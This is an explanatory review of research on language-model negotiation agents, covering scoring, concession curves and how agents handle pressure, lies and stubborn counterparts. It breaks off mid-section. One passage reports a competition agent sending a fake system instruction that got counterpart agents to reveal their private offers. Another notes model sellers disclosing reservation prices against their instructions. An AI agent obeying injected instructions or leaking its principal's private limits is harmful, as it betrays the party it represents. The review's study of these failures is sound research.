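# How Language Model Agents Fail Against Aggressive, Deceptive or Inflexible Counterparts in Negotiation

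## How agents negotiate and how the result is scored

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes actions on behalf of a person or company. In a negotiation, the agent reads the other party's messages, replies in ordinary language, and makes or accepts offers. The other party, called the counterpart, may be another model, a simpler program or a person. Researchers were already training neural networks on human bargaining dialogues in 2017, but current models can bargain from written instructions alone. However, an agent that reaches reasonable deals with a cooperative counterpart may give away most of the gains, or lose the deal, when the counterpart threatens, lies or refuses to compromise.

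Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use these agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to a GlobeNewswire (2026) release on research from the MIT Sloan School of Management. Walmart's agent comes from Pactum, which credits the agent on its website with extending payment terms across thousands of suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026).

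PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) notes that companies are still deciding how much authority to give agents. Vendr, which sells agents that negotiate software purchases by email, has the customer approve the strategy and the target before the agent sends anything. In *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, 鲍 relays a similar account from Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing start-up Lio. Keil says his customers start with negotiations worth $10,000 or $20,000 and check the agent's proposal in every round, then give it more authority as they come to trust it. Both vendors are describing their own products, so their accounts are better evidence that companies use these agents than that the agents negotiate well.

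Consumer agents are at an earlier stage. Anthropic has tested agents that trade for people in an experiment called Project Deal. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that before Anthropic sends its own agents to haggle for users, it is consulting law firms to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side.

### What an agent receives and produces

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions given to a buyer and a seller haggling over Amazon listings. One listing is for a men's cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's instructions state its role, the product description, a private budget of $56 and a limit of six turns. They also tell it to "spend as little money as possible, not just reaching your budget". The seller gets the same listing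 and a private cost of $23.24, which it is told not to disclose.

At each turn, the program that runs the negotiation gives the model these instructions and the dialogue so far. The model then writes private reasoning, a short message, and a formal action, in that order. The program removes the reasoning before the counterpart sees the reply. The formal action can be to offer a price, reject the last offer, accept it at exactly the stated price, or quit.

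Only the formal action counts as a commitment. When Liu and colleagues ran the cologne sale with a model that had no negotiation training, the buyer opened at $50. The seller wrote that it would accept $60, but its formal action was a plain rejection, so it had not committed to that price. The buyer then offered $56, saying this was its maximum, and the seller accepted.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give their agents separate commands for making an offer and for sending a message. They explain that a price mentioned in free conversation could be an offer, a hypothetical or a reference to the market, so a computer cannot reliably score the result. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), an experiment on supply contracts that cover both a quantity and a payment, instead uses a second language model to read the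 whole conversation and extract the deal. This lets the agents talk more naturally, but the second model may misread the conversation.

Most of these experiments use alternating offers. One party proposes a price, and the other accepts, leaves or makes a counter-offer. They take turns until one accepts or leaves, or the rounds run out. In Bergemann and colleagues' version, the seller posts a list price, the buyer makes the first bid, and talks last at most ten rounds. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule that neither party may take back a concession, so a buyer who has offered $50 cannot later offer $40.

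The protocol affects what an agent can learn and when. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), buyer and seller name their prices simultaneously, so neither sees the other's price for that round before naming its own. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint, so a bid of $50 and an ask of $40 produce a sale at $45.

### Measuring the bargain

A party's reservation price is the worst price it can accept without being better off with no deal. For a buyer this is the highest acceptable price, and for a seller the lowest. Both sides gain from a deal at any price between the two reservation prices. These prices form the bargaining range, which the literature calls the "zone of possible agreement".

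Suppose that the buyer's budget is still $56 but the seller's cost is $30, which makes the arithmetic easier. The bargaining range is $26 wide. If they agree on $50, the buyer gains $6 and the seller gains $20. The surplus share is the fraction of the range that one party captures:

Buyer's share = (budget − price) / (budget − cost) = (56 − 50) / (56 − 30) = 6/26, or 23%

Seller's share = (price − cost) / (budget − cost) = (50 − 30) / (56 − 30) = 20/26, or 77%

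Neither party can do this calculation during the negotiation because each knows only its own limit. The buyer sees a price $6 under budget but has no direct way of knowing that the seller gained $20.

Reservation prices depend on the outside option, which is what a party gets if talks fail. Negotiation textbooks call the best such option a "BATNA" (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). If the buyer can get the same cologne in another shop for $48, $48 is the most it should pay here, whatever its budget. The bargaining range shrinks to $18, and the deal at $50 becomes a mistake for the buyer. Zhang and colleagues set the outside option to zero for both sides, and *Used Car Salesbots?* does the same. This simplifies scoring but leaves out a major source of bargaining power in real markets.

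The deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, is easy to count but can be badly misleading. In tests by Liu and colleagues, three models acting as buyers each closed about 92% of the deals that were open to them. The one that the researchers had trained to bargain captured 84% of the surplus in its completed deals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning captured 44% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode captured 33%.

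Surplus share has the opposite weakness, since it covers only the deals that close. If a buyer in the $56/$30 example offers $31 and never moves, its share is 25/26, or 96%, when a seller accepts. But if only one seller in ten accepts, the buyer gains an average of $2.50 per negotiation, less than half of what it would gain by paying $50 every time. GlobeNewswire describes a similar case in the MIT competition, where agents from entrants in more than 40 countries met in over 180,000 negotiations. One entrant told its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value.

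Multiplying the two measures gives the share that an agent captures across all negotiations in which a good deal was possible, with failed talks counting as zero. Zhang and colleagues report all three figures for 13 models, and four of them show how the measures can part ways:

| Model | Deal rate | Surplus share when a deal closes | Surplus share over all feasible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
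| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

Doubao has the highest deal rate of the 13 models but ranks near the bottom on surplus. GLM-5.1 gets the best terms when it reaches a deal, but it fails to reach one often enough that it ranks just behind Claude.

Even the combined score applies only where a good deal exists. If the seller's cost is $60 and the buyer's budget is $56, there is no bargaining range. At $58, each side would lose $2. Both agents should walk away, and an evaluator who counted every agreement as a success would reward them for making a bad deal.

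Bergemann and colleagues scored 400 listings with a bargaining range separately from 200 without one. Across the five models they tested, sellers accepted a loss in up to 2.3% of the cases without a range, and buyers in up to 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 newer models, and only one agreed to any deal when there was no range, in 0.17% of cases. Some weaker models are much less reliable. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, exceeded its budget in about 16% of its negotiations in the main test by Liu and colleagues.

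Liu and colleagues combine all of this into one score for training. A good deal scores the buyer's share of the surplus, walking away scores zero, and a deal above budget scores below zero. An offer above budget ends the talks at once and takes a full point off the buyer's score. An agent therefore never scores higher by forcing a bad deal than by walking away.

### Best responses and exploitability

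Interpreting a score also requires a benchmark, such as the payoff from a best response, which is the strategy that earns the most against a given counterpart strategy. If a seller always accepts any profitable offer in the last round, the buyer's best response is to stall until then and offer $31. Stalling with low bids would earn nothing against a seller who leaves after two of them.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the counterpart as a program with fixed rules, because computing a best response requires knowing exactly how the counterpart behaves. They then calculated the policy that earns the most against it on average and compared each agent with that policy. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76% of this standard, GPT-5.5 reached 67% and GPT-4o-mini reached 22%. The standard applies only to this simulated counterpart, and the researchers do not claim that the same policy is best for bargaining with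 a person.

Exploitability is the amount that a well-informed counterpart can gain, over a theoretical benchmark, by playing the best response to the agent. One possible benchmark is an even split of the surplus, which is the Nash bargaining solution when failed talks are worth zero to both sides and each side values money in proportion to its amount. In the $56/$30 example, an even split means a price of $43, which gives each party $13.

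Suppose a buyer agent raises its bid to its full budget whenever the seller refuses twice. A seller who discovers this will refuse twice, sell at $56 and gain $26. The agent's exploitability is the extra $13. Its average score in ordinary tests might look fine, because few counterparts there would try this.

### Three kinds of difficult counterpart

An aggressive counterpart applies pressure through threats, insults or extreme demands. Liu and colleagues created one by adding a paragraph to the seller's instructions telling it to be rude and intimidating. They used the same method to create a begging seller, which applies softer emotional pressure. Agents typically respond to pressure by capitulating, which means conceding more than the counterpart's real position requires, in the extreme case beyond their own limit. Even mild pressure can be enough. The untrained cologne buyer raised its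 offer from $50 to its maximum of $56 after a single refusal, although the seller would have made a profit at $24.

Deceptive counterparts make false claims about their costs, rival offers or the rules of the exchange. In another run of the cologne sale, the seller claimed that it could not go below $30 when its cost was $23.24. An agent shows credulity when it acts on such claims without allowing for the counterpart's motive to lie. Some lies work only on machines, such as the fake system instruction that one agent sent in the MIT competition. The message asked the counterpart to list its offers from opening to final and promised that the answer would stay hidden. Counterparts believed it and revealed their private information.

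The third kind, the inflexible counterpart, states its terms and does not change them. The typical error against it is deadlock, which means ending without a deal when one would have benefited both sides. A buyer with $56 to spend should accept $50 from a seller who will not go lower, because the buyer ends up $6 better off than with no deal. If the seller will not go below $60, the buyer should leave. The seller may sound identical in both cases, and both negotiations may end without a sale, so only someone who knows the buyer's and seller's reservation prices can tell a deadlock from a correct refusal.

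The type of counterpart only loosely predicts the agent's error. Stubbornness can wear an agent down until it overpays, and insults can drive it out of a deal that it should have taken. The types can also overlap, as when a seller pressures the agent by falsely claiming to have another buyer waiting. This complicates any remedy, since an agent that learns to hold firm against threats may also hold firm against a seller who really cannot go lower.

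### Self-play and cross-play

Results also depend on the agent's counterpart. In self-play, an agent negotiates with a copy of itself, in training or testing, while in cross-play it negotiates with different agents. Bergemann and colleagues ran both, pairing each of five models from 2025 with itself and with the other four, in both roles.

The same agent can score very differently under the two arrangements. As the buyer, OpenAI's o3 captured 32% of the surplus against a copy of itself and 62% against DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly with itself, with 48.5% going to the buyer and 51.5% to the seller. That looks like competent bargaining, but DeepSeek-V3 kept only 38% as the seller against o3.

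Zhang and colleagues point out a problem with cross-play. When both parties are language models, a low score may reflect a weak agent or a strong counterpart, and the evaluator cannot easily tell which. Their programmed counterpart avoids this problem. Its price and decision are set before a language model puts them into words, so the tone of a message never changes the offer. If an agent concedes more to a seller who sounds angry, the evaluator can check whether the seller's actual position gave the agent any reason to.

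## Fixed patterns of offers that ignore bargaining power

A party's concession curve plots its offers by round. It shows how much the party gave up and when, but not what it wrote. Two buyers may both finish at $235,000, one after giving way in the first few rounds and the other after holding out until the last. A skilled negotiator adapts the curve to its position, holding out longer when it has other offers or plenty of time. Tests suggest that small language models often end up at much the same price whichever side has more bargaining power.

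### Conceding early or late

The usual formula comes from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, who were designing programs to bargain over services inside British Telecom, such as surveying a customer's site. Each program has a deadline and a range of acceptable values, and it moves through the range as the deadline approaches. For a buyer that starts at the bottom of its range, the simplest version of the rule is:

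Offer = lowest price + (highest price − lowest price) × t^(1/β)

Here t is the fraction of the available time that has passed, and β controls the timing of concessions. Suppose a house buyer moves from $225,000 to $235,000. If β is 1, the offers rise in a straight line and reach $230,000 halfway through. If β is 2, the halfway offer is $225,000 + $10,000 × 0.5^(1/2), or about $232,071, so the buyer has already made most of its concessions. If β is 0.5, the halfway offer is $225,000 + $10,000 × 0.5^2, or $227,500, and three quarters of the movement is still to come.

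Faratin and colleagues call the early pattern "Conceder" (β above 1) and the late one "Boulware" (β below 1). *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the main study of concession curves in language models, prints the same formula with e in place of β but swaps the two labels. This must be a mistake, because the arithmetic above shows that the value below 1 produces the lower halfway offer. *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, a companion paper by the original team (Sierra, Faratin and Jennings), also has Boulware below 1.

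*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) still uses the formula, applying it to a broker that negotiates freight rates with carriers, and sets β from the spread of rates open to the broker. If the spread is 4% or less, β is 3 and the broker concedes quickly. If it is above 8%, β is 0.4 and the broker holds firm.

A curve that depends only on time ignores bargaining power, so the 1998 model includes other rules that account for it. One rule moves the deadline according to how many parties the agent is talking to. In Sierra and colleagues' formula, the time left is a constant multiplied by the square of the number of sellers, divided by the total number of offers exchanged with them. A buyer that has exchanged four offers with a single seller gets 1/4 of the constant. A buyer that has exchanged four offers with each of three sellers gets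 9/12, or three times as long, and can concede more slowly. Another rule copies the counterpart's concessions, so if the seller comes down by £2, the buyer goes up by £2. The designer can also combine the rules and give each one a weight.

These programs could therefore respond to bargaining power, but only because a designer had decided which number mattered and how it should affect their offers. A language model usually gets the same information as a sentence in its instructions, such as "you have several options", and has to infer how it should affect its next offer.

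### An S-shaped curve and its rigidity index

The power law bends in only one direction. It cannot describe a buyer that holds firm, moves quickly and then holds firm again, so Shah and colleagues use a different curve:

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

In this formula, x is the turn, y is the offer and tanh is a function that rises in an S shape from −1 to 1. The parameter d is the centre of the curve, and b is half the total distance the party would move. The pace is a, and a larger value means that the movement takes fewer turns. The parameter c shifts the curve sideways, and the offer changes fastest at turn c/a. The researchers fitted the curve separately to the buyer and the seller in each negotiation, then took the median parameters for each model.

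For example, a buyer whose curve is centred at $230,000, with b = $5,000, a = 0.66 and c = 1.98, offers about $225,700, $227,100, $230,000, $232,900, $234,300 and $234,800 over six turns. More than half of the curve's full $10,000 span falls between turns 2 and 4.

The Concession-Rigidity Index is meant to capture this bunching. It is the fraction of the negotiation that lies outside the fast stretch:

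Index = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

T is the number of turns. For the example buyer, the fast stretch lasts 1.32/0.66 = 2 turns, so the index is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The index is near 1 when concessions come in one short burst and near 0 when they are steady throughout.

The 1.32 comes from the distance between the two "elbows" of the S, where the curve bends most sharply. The second derivative, which measures the bend, is −2a²b sech²(u) tanh(u), where u = ax − c and sech²(u) = 1 − tanh²(u). Its size peaks when tanh²(u) = 1/3, which puts the elbows at u ≈ ±0.66, or about 1.32/|a| turns apart.

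The derivation in *LLM Rationalis?* is different and wrong. It sets the second derivative itself to zero, which would give the midpoint of the S, where the curve does not bend. It then states the condition as sech²(u) = 1/2, which gives u = ±0.88 and a width of 1.76/|a|. With that width, the example buyer would score 0.56 instead of 0.67. The constant in the index is correct for the elbows, but it does not follow from the stated condition.

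The index itself has more serious problems. It goes below zero whenever |a| × T is less than 1.32, although Shah and colleagues state that it always lies between 0 and 1. The fast stretch may also fall partly after the last turn, in which case the index counts movement that never took place. The curves are also hard to fit, because each has four parameters and the negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average. If both parties made an offer in every turn, there are only five or six points to determine each curve. If they alternated, there are fewer points than parameters, and many different curves would fit equally well.

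The paper also describes the index as the fraction of turns in which an agent refuses to concede or repeats its last offer, which is a different quantity. The example buyer raised its offer every time, so its rigidity is zero by this count, but the formula gives 0.67. A buyer that offers $225,000 six times in a row has a rigidity of 100% by the count. The formula gives it no definite score, because b is zero and any value of a fits a flat line. This makes the formula of little use for studying inflexible counterparts.

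In an appendix, the researchers propose a variant that counts the turns in which the party concedes at or above a chosen fraction of its top speed. This variant does stay between 0 and 1, but the result depends heavily on the fraction. At 10%, which they suggest as an example, the example buyer's fast stretch lasts 5.5 turns and the buyer's score falls from 0.67 to 0.08.

Their other measure, burstiness, is meant to capture a party's fastest rate of concession. On the raw curve this is |a| × |b|, or $3,300 per turn for the example buyer. Before multiplying, Shah and colleagues rescale a and b to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations in the study, so the scores are not in dollars and one extreme negotiation can change the scores of all the others.

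### The same house sold by people and by models

The human data come from *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), which adapted a teaching exercise about buying a house. Both sides knew the asking price was $240,000 and saw recent sales of similar homes. The buyer's private valuation was $235,000 and the seller's was $225,000, so the midpoint of the bargaining range was $230,000. Participants earned a bonus that depended on the price, got none if they failed to agree, and forfeited their earnings if they disclosed their valuation. Each person negotiated twice with different partners, once by typing numbers and once over an audio call.

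The average price was almost the same in both versions, $229,900 with numbers and $229,800 with speech. But prices varied much less with speech, with a standard deviation of $3,100 compared to $10,400. Negotiations also ended in agreement more often with speech, 97% of the time compared to 90% with numbers.

Shah and colleagues gave similar instructions to four small OpenAI models and ran 100 negotiations for each, all in self-play. These are their medians for negotiations in natural language, with the buyer's surplus share worked out from the deal price:

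| Negotiators | Median deal | Buyer's surplus share | Index, buyer | Index, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.008 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 65% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 87% | 0.11 | 0.56 |

When the models could exchange only numbers, the medians hardly changed. Two models still settled at $225,000, and the other two at $226,000 and $228,000.

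Human buyers scored as more rigid on the index than every model buyer, while the scores of human and model sellers overlapped. Rigidity here means that concessions come in a short burst, which can be a sign of patience. For example, a person who waits for the other side to move and then closes the gap in two offers scores high. GPT-4.1-mini scored almost zero as a buyer, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a sign of "over-compliance".

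That reading does not fit the prices well. A buyer that pays $225,000 has captured the whole bargaining range. The researchers also describe the model buyers' habit of starting from $225,000 as a failure to assert value, but no buyer could get a better price from a seller who sticks to its limit. The sellers were the ones who bargained badly. Several revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions.

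The comparison of openings is also unreliable. Shah and colleagues use "anchor" for both the first offer and d, the centre of the fitted curve. Their human anchors are $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If these were first offers, the typical buyer would have opened above the seller's price, leaving nothing to negotiate. Heddaya and colleagues found early offers as low as $170,000 from buyers and as high as $270,000 from sellers. The human figures must therefore be centres, so they do not show that people open more moderately than models. An unambiguous measure of first offers would be useful because Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that opening anchors also heavily influence deals over several issues.

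The turn counts also differ. Heddaya and colleagues report an average of 29.2 turns and 17.9 new offers in the numbers-only version, whereas Shah and colleagues list 5.1 turns for people in that version. Because the index includes the number of turns, T, the human scores depend on which count is right.

People may have reached the middle of the bargaining range by pricing the house, without inferring anything about the other side's limit. Shah and colleagues take the human midpoint as a sign that people recognised the range. However, the house in the exercise has 1,846 square feet, and the most similar home on the list of recent sales, at 1,875 square feet, sold for $233,600. At the same price per square foot, the house is worth almost exactly $230,000, the middle of the range.

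The models' tactics were also repetitive. Shah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the strategies in each conversation, and human reviewers checked a sample. The most common strategy for GPT-4.1-nano (50%) and GPT-4o-mini (34%) was to open with an anchor and concede gradually, which people did 18% of the time. People most often listened and asked questions (30%), which no model did more than 5% of the time.

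### Six versions of unequal power

A second kind of rigidity is failing to adapt to changed circumstances. To test for it, Shah and colleagues rewrote the instructions to create six scenarios. In four of them, one side was strong or weak and the other was neutral. In the other two, both sides were strong or both were weak. The strong seller had a house in very high demand and was in no hurry to sell. The weak seller was in a recession and wanted to sell "come what may". The strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from, while the weak buyer had new children, an impatient wife and no other leads. Each scenario came in two versions, one with a description of the house and recent sales nearby and one without.

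If the models used their power, the price should be higher with a strong seller than with a weak one, and lower with a strong buyer than with a weak one. The median deals, in thousands of dollars, were:

| Model | House facts | Weak seller | Strong seller | Weak buyer | Strong buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 232.5 | 232.5 | 233.8 | 230.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
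| GPT-4.1-nano | Yes | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | No | 232.5 | 232.5 | 235.0 | 231.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 227.5 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 235.0 | 226.3 | 233.8 | 235.0 |
| o4-mini | No | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

The table allows 16 comparisons between a weak party and a strong one. The median price stayed the same in 11 of them, moved in the right direction in two, and moved in the wrong direction in three. The largest change was in the wrong direction, with o4-mini selling for $8,700 more as a weak seller than as a strong one.

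Adding facts about the house often mattered more than changing who had the power. GPT-4.1-mini's median rose by between $5,000 and $8,800 when it saw them, but went down by only $3,800 when the buyer changed from weak to strong. Many of the deals are at one edge of the bargaining range or the other. With the house facts, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 in five of the six scenarios and GPT-4o-mini at $225,000 in all six. (The text of the paper gives these counts as four and three, which does not match its own table.)

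The offers along the way followed no consistent logic either. Weak sellers often still opened near $235,000, and most model buyers stayed near $225,000 whether they were strong or weak. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded fastest in the scenario where it had the advantage. GPT-4.1-nano was the only model whose index clearly varied with its power, but the direction depended on whether it had the house facts. With them, its score was 0.71 when strong and 0.54 when weak. Without them, it was 0.24 when strong and 0.74 when weak.

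In the runs without the house facts, Shah and colleagues call GPT-4.1-mini's buyer rigid because its burstiness stayed at about 0.2 in every scenario, but also fully flexible because its rigidity index was zero. These labels refer to different kinds of rigidity, and both numbers fit a buyer that moves slowly and evenly. The buyer did not adjust to its bargaining power, since it behaved the same way whether it was desperate for a house or had several to choose from.

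Three weaknesses in the design limit how far the failures can be attributed to the models. First, the printed instructions give both the strong and the weak buyer a target price of $225,000, so a buyer that keeps offering $225,000 may simply be following them. Second, the reservation prices stay at $225,000 and $235,000 throughout. The weak seller wants to sell at any cost but must refuse anything below $225,000, just like the strong seller. Because only the story conveys bargaining power, no theory predicts how far the price should move, and a test can check only the direction. Third, the neutral party isn't given the story, so a strong seller has to convey its strength through what it writes or by holding firm.

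Third, no people took part in the six scenarios. Shah and colleagues contrast the models with humans who adapt smoothly to the situation, but every pair in their human data had the same two valuations and no such differences in power. The experiment shows that these models respond poorly to changes in their position, but not how well people would have done with the same instructions.

### Larger models respond, but too little

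*When LLM Agents Negotiate* quantifies bargaining power by how much each side loses from delay, and both agents know these losses. A patient party has a discount factor of 0.9, so a dollar agreed one round later is worth 90 cents to it. The most impatient party has a factor of 0.4, so the same dollar is worth only 40 cents. In theory, the more patient side should get most of the surplus.

The nine models, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, shifted the split towards the more patient side, but all nine kept it closer to even than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, buyers captured 40% of the surplus, compared with a theoretical benchmark of about 13%. When the buyer was much more patient, buyers captured 71%, compared with a benchmark of about 91%. The buyer's share differed by 31 percentage points between the two cases, while the benchmark differed by about 78.

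Language models therefore do not always ignore bargaining power. But these agents made less than half of the adjustment, even though they had exact figures for both sides, which few real negotiators have. Of the factors the experiment varied, patience had the strongest influence on the split, but it accounted for only about 14% of the total variation between deals.

GPT-4o-mini appears in both studies. Its self-play gave the buyer the entire surplus in the house sale but only 40% in the supply contracts. The tasks differ, but a model with a built-in preference for buyers should not favor the seller in either. The fixed price of $225,000 therefore probably depends a good deal on the instructions and setting.

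Self-play results can also mislead, as they did with DeepSeek-V3's even split. As a buyer, Qwen3-Max captured 91% of the surplus against itself but 61% against Gemini-3-Pro. As a seller, it kept only 27% on average against the two rival models, so much of the 91% came from its weakness as a seller. Similarly, a deal at $225,000 between two copies of GPT-4o-mini could come from a stubborn buyer, a seller that gives in, or both.

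The house-sale experiment is good evidence that an agent can negotiate fluently and reach a deal while barely using the leverage in its instructions. This is a practical risk for anyone who plans to use a small model and describe its bargaining position in a few sentences. But the experiment tested only four small models from 2024 and 2025, so it doesn't show how current systems behave, and the sample is too narrow to support the paper's claim that better models do not negotiate better. None of the models faced a counterpart with a different style, so it is also unclear whether a fixed pattern of offers would persist against someone who refuses to move.

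Zhang and colleagues' programmed counterpart is better suited to such questions. Its urgency shifts in one set of negotiations, which tests whether an agent adapts to time pressure. The researchers also run three simple programs, which concede at fixed rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, through the same 1,800 negotiations as the language models. If a model earns no more than the best of these programs, its ability to read the situation has not improved its offers.

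## Reading the counterpart without acting on it

To adapt to a counterpart, an agent has to notice what the counterpart does, form a belief about its type and limits, and use that belief to choose an offer. When an agent's offers hardly respond to its situation, any of these three steps may have failed. Suppose a seller of the cologne asks for $60, then $54, $51 and $50. The buyer first has to notice that the concessions are shrinking. It then has to infer why, perhaps because the seller's limit is just below $50 or because the seller wants it to think so. Finally, it has to use that belief to choose a bid, such as $48 instead of another $35.

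The outcome alone cannot show which step failed. A buyer that overlooked the pattern and a buyer that understood it but kept bidding $35 both end without a deal. Researchers can separate the steps by asking the agent what it believes about the counterpart or by reading its private reasoning. They can also give the agent the correct belief and see whether its offers improve. If they do, the agent's inference was at fault. If they don't, either the agent cannot use the belief or the belief makes little difference in that negotiation.

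### A car sale over ten terms

Cosentino and colleagues gave agents information about each other in a simulated car sale. Buyer and seller negotiated ten terms, including the price, trade-in value, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly chosen weights for these terms. The researchers scored each contract for each agent from 0 (the worst it could accept) to 1 (its ideal).

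The instructions listed each agent's own preferences as critical, important or flexible, and told it to give up flexible items to win critical ones. Informed agents also got a similar list for the counterpart, along with advice on exploiting it. The advice described the counterpart's critical items as leverage and warned the agent never to give them away for free. Copies of Qwen3-235B played both sides in 100 negotiations per condition:

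| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069, more than three times the standard error of that estimate, while the seller lost 0.044, less than twice its standard error. We can therefore conclude more safely that the information did not help the seller than that it did harm. A repeat with DeepSeek-R1 supports this reading, since the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016.

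The scores appear to cover only completed deals, because their standard errors are too small for failed talks to have been included as zeros. If failed talks count as zero, the buyer averages about 0.56 whether or not the seller is informed, and the seller's average drops from 0.39 to 0.31. But the failure rate is noisy. In a second experiment, the same uninformed setup failed 5% of the time instead of 13%. With DeepSeek-R1, the failure rates were nearly equal, and the buyer still gains when failed talks count as zero.

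The informed agents did understand what the other side wanted. A language model read their private reasoning and extracted each claim about the counterpart. A claim was correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most heavily weighted terms and gave the right direction. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. However, these agents' instructions contained the answers, so their accuracy comes partly from repeating them. The uninformed agents are better evidence of inference, since they beat chance using only the conversation.

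### A concession with and without a return

A simpler sale with two terms shows how an agent can use a correct belief and still gain nothing. A seller is offering a car for $30,000 with delivery in four weeks. It knows that the buyer is in a hurry. Each week sooner is worth $600 to the buyer and costs the seller $200. The seller could make either of these offers next:

| Next offer | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Total |
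|---|---|---|---|
| One week, $31,200 | +$600 | +$600 | +$1,200 |
| One week, $30,000 | −$600 | +$1,800 | +$1,200 |

Both offers use the belief that the buyer wants speed, but only the first makes the buyer pay for it. The total gain is the same, so the two offers score equally on joint welfare. This fits the car sale, where the two sides' combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 when both were informed, but the seller's score did not rise.

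Cosentino and colleagues measured this turn by turn. Their first measure, concession toward the counterpart, adds up the movements in directions the agent believes the counterpart wants. The second, own gain, averages the movements in the agent's favour across its top priorities. Both measures express each movement as a fraction of the term's range. If delivery can vary by ten weeks and price by $20,000, both offers above score 3/10, or 0.3, for concession. If price is the seller's only top priority, the first offer scores 1,200/20,000, or 0.06, for own gain, and the second scores zero.

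In the experiment, an agent's own gain was typically near zero or negative on turns when it made a concession. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get less in return for its concessions. Qwen sellers generally moved towards the preferences they inferred for the buyer, while Qwen buyers moved away from those they inferred for the seller. With DeepSeek-R1, both sides moved towards the other's inferred preferences, so only the result for sellers held across the two models.

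Own gain is a rough measure because it gives every top priority the same weight. If delivery were also one of the seller's priorities, the profitable offer above would score (0.06 − 0.3)/2, or −0.12, even though it leaves the seller $600 better off. The measure also doesn't count any favour that the counterpart returns in a later turn. And because the buyer and seller always want the price to move in opposite directions, a price cut counts as a loss for the seller even when it closes a good deal.

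The final contracts are stronger evidence. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers that conceded on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers that did not, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

Opening prices also mattered more than they should have. In 123 sedan sales, the final price was strongly related to the first price proposed and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. If the agents had traded across terms, a seller that cared a great deal about price would have got a high one and given up more elsewhere. The researchers did not set the opening prices, so the link between opening and final prices is a correlation, but it suggests that the agents adjusted from the first number in the conversation instead of working out what each term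 was worth.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem by making both agents plan a trade before every offer. Each agent had to name a term to concede and a term to demand, then complete the sentence "I'll give them ___ IF they give me ___". This did not help. The researchers measured efficiency by how far each deal was from the nearest contract that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other. Among informed agents, this distance rose from 0.053 to 0.058. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, although a difference of that size could be chance.

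In one example, a buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it could include accessories but needed the trade-in back at $5,000. Both proposed sensible trades, but the seller never addressed the buyer's offer.

The agents used the information to find better deals overall. Without the planning step, informing both sides cut the distance to an efficient contract from 0.084 to 0.053. However, the informed side did not reliably capture the gains.

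The instructions may have contributed to this. They told agents that making a deal was important and, from turn 16, told them to converge on one. An agent's limit was also the worst contract in its permitted range, so almost any deal was better than no deal and neither side had much reason to hold out. Agents with a good outside option might use the same information more aggressively.

### A counterpart with known rules

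Zhang and colleagues run a tighter test in TERMS-Bench, where the agent negotiates with a programmed counterpart. They model the negotiation as a Bayesian game, in which each party has private information, called its type, that the other can only assign probabilities to. The counterpart's type consists of its reservation price, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent sees only prices and messages.

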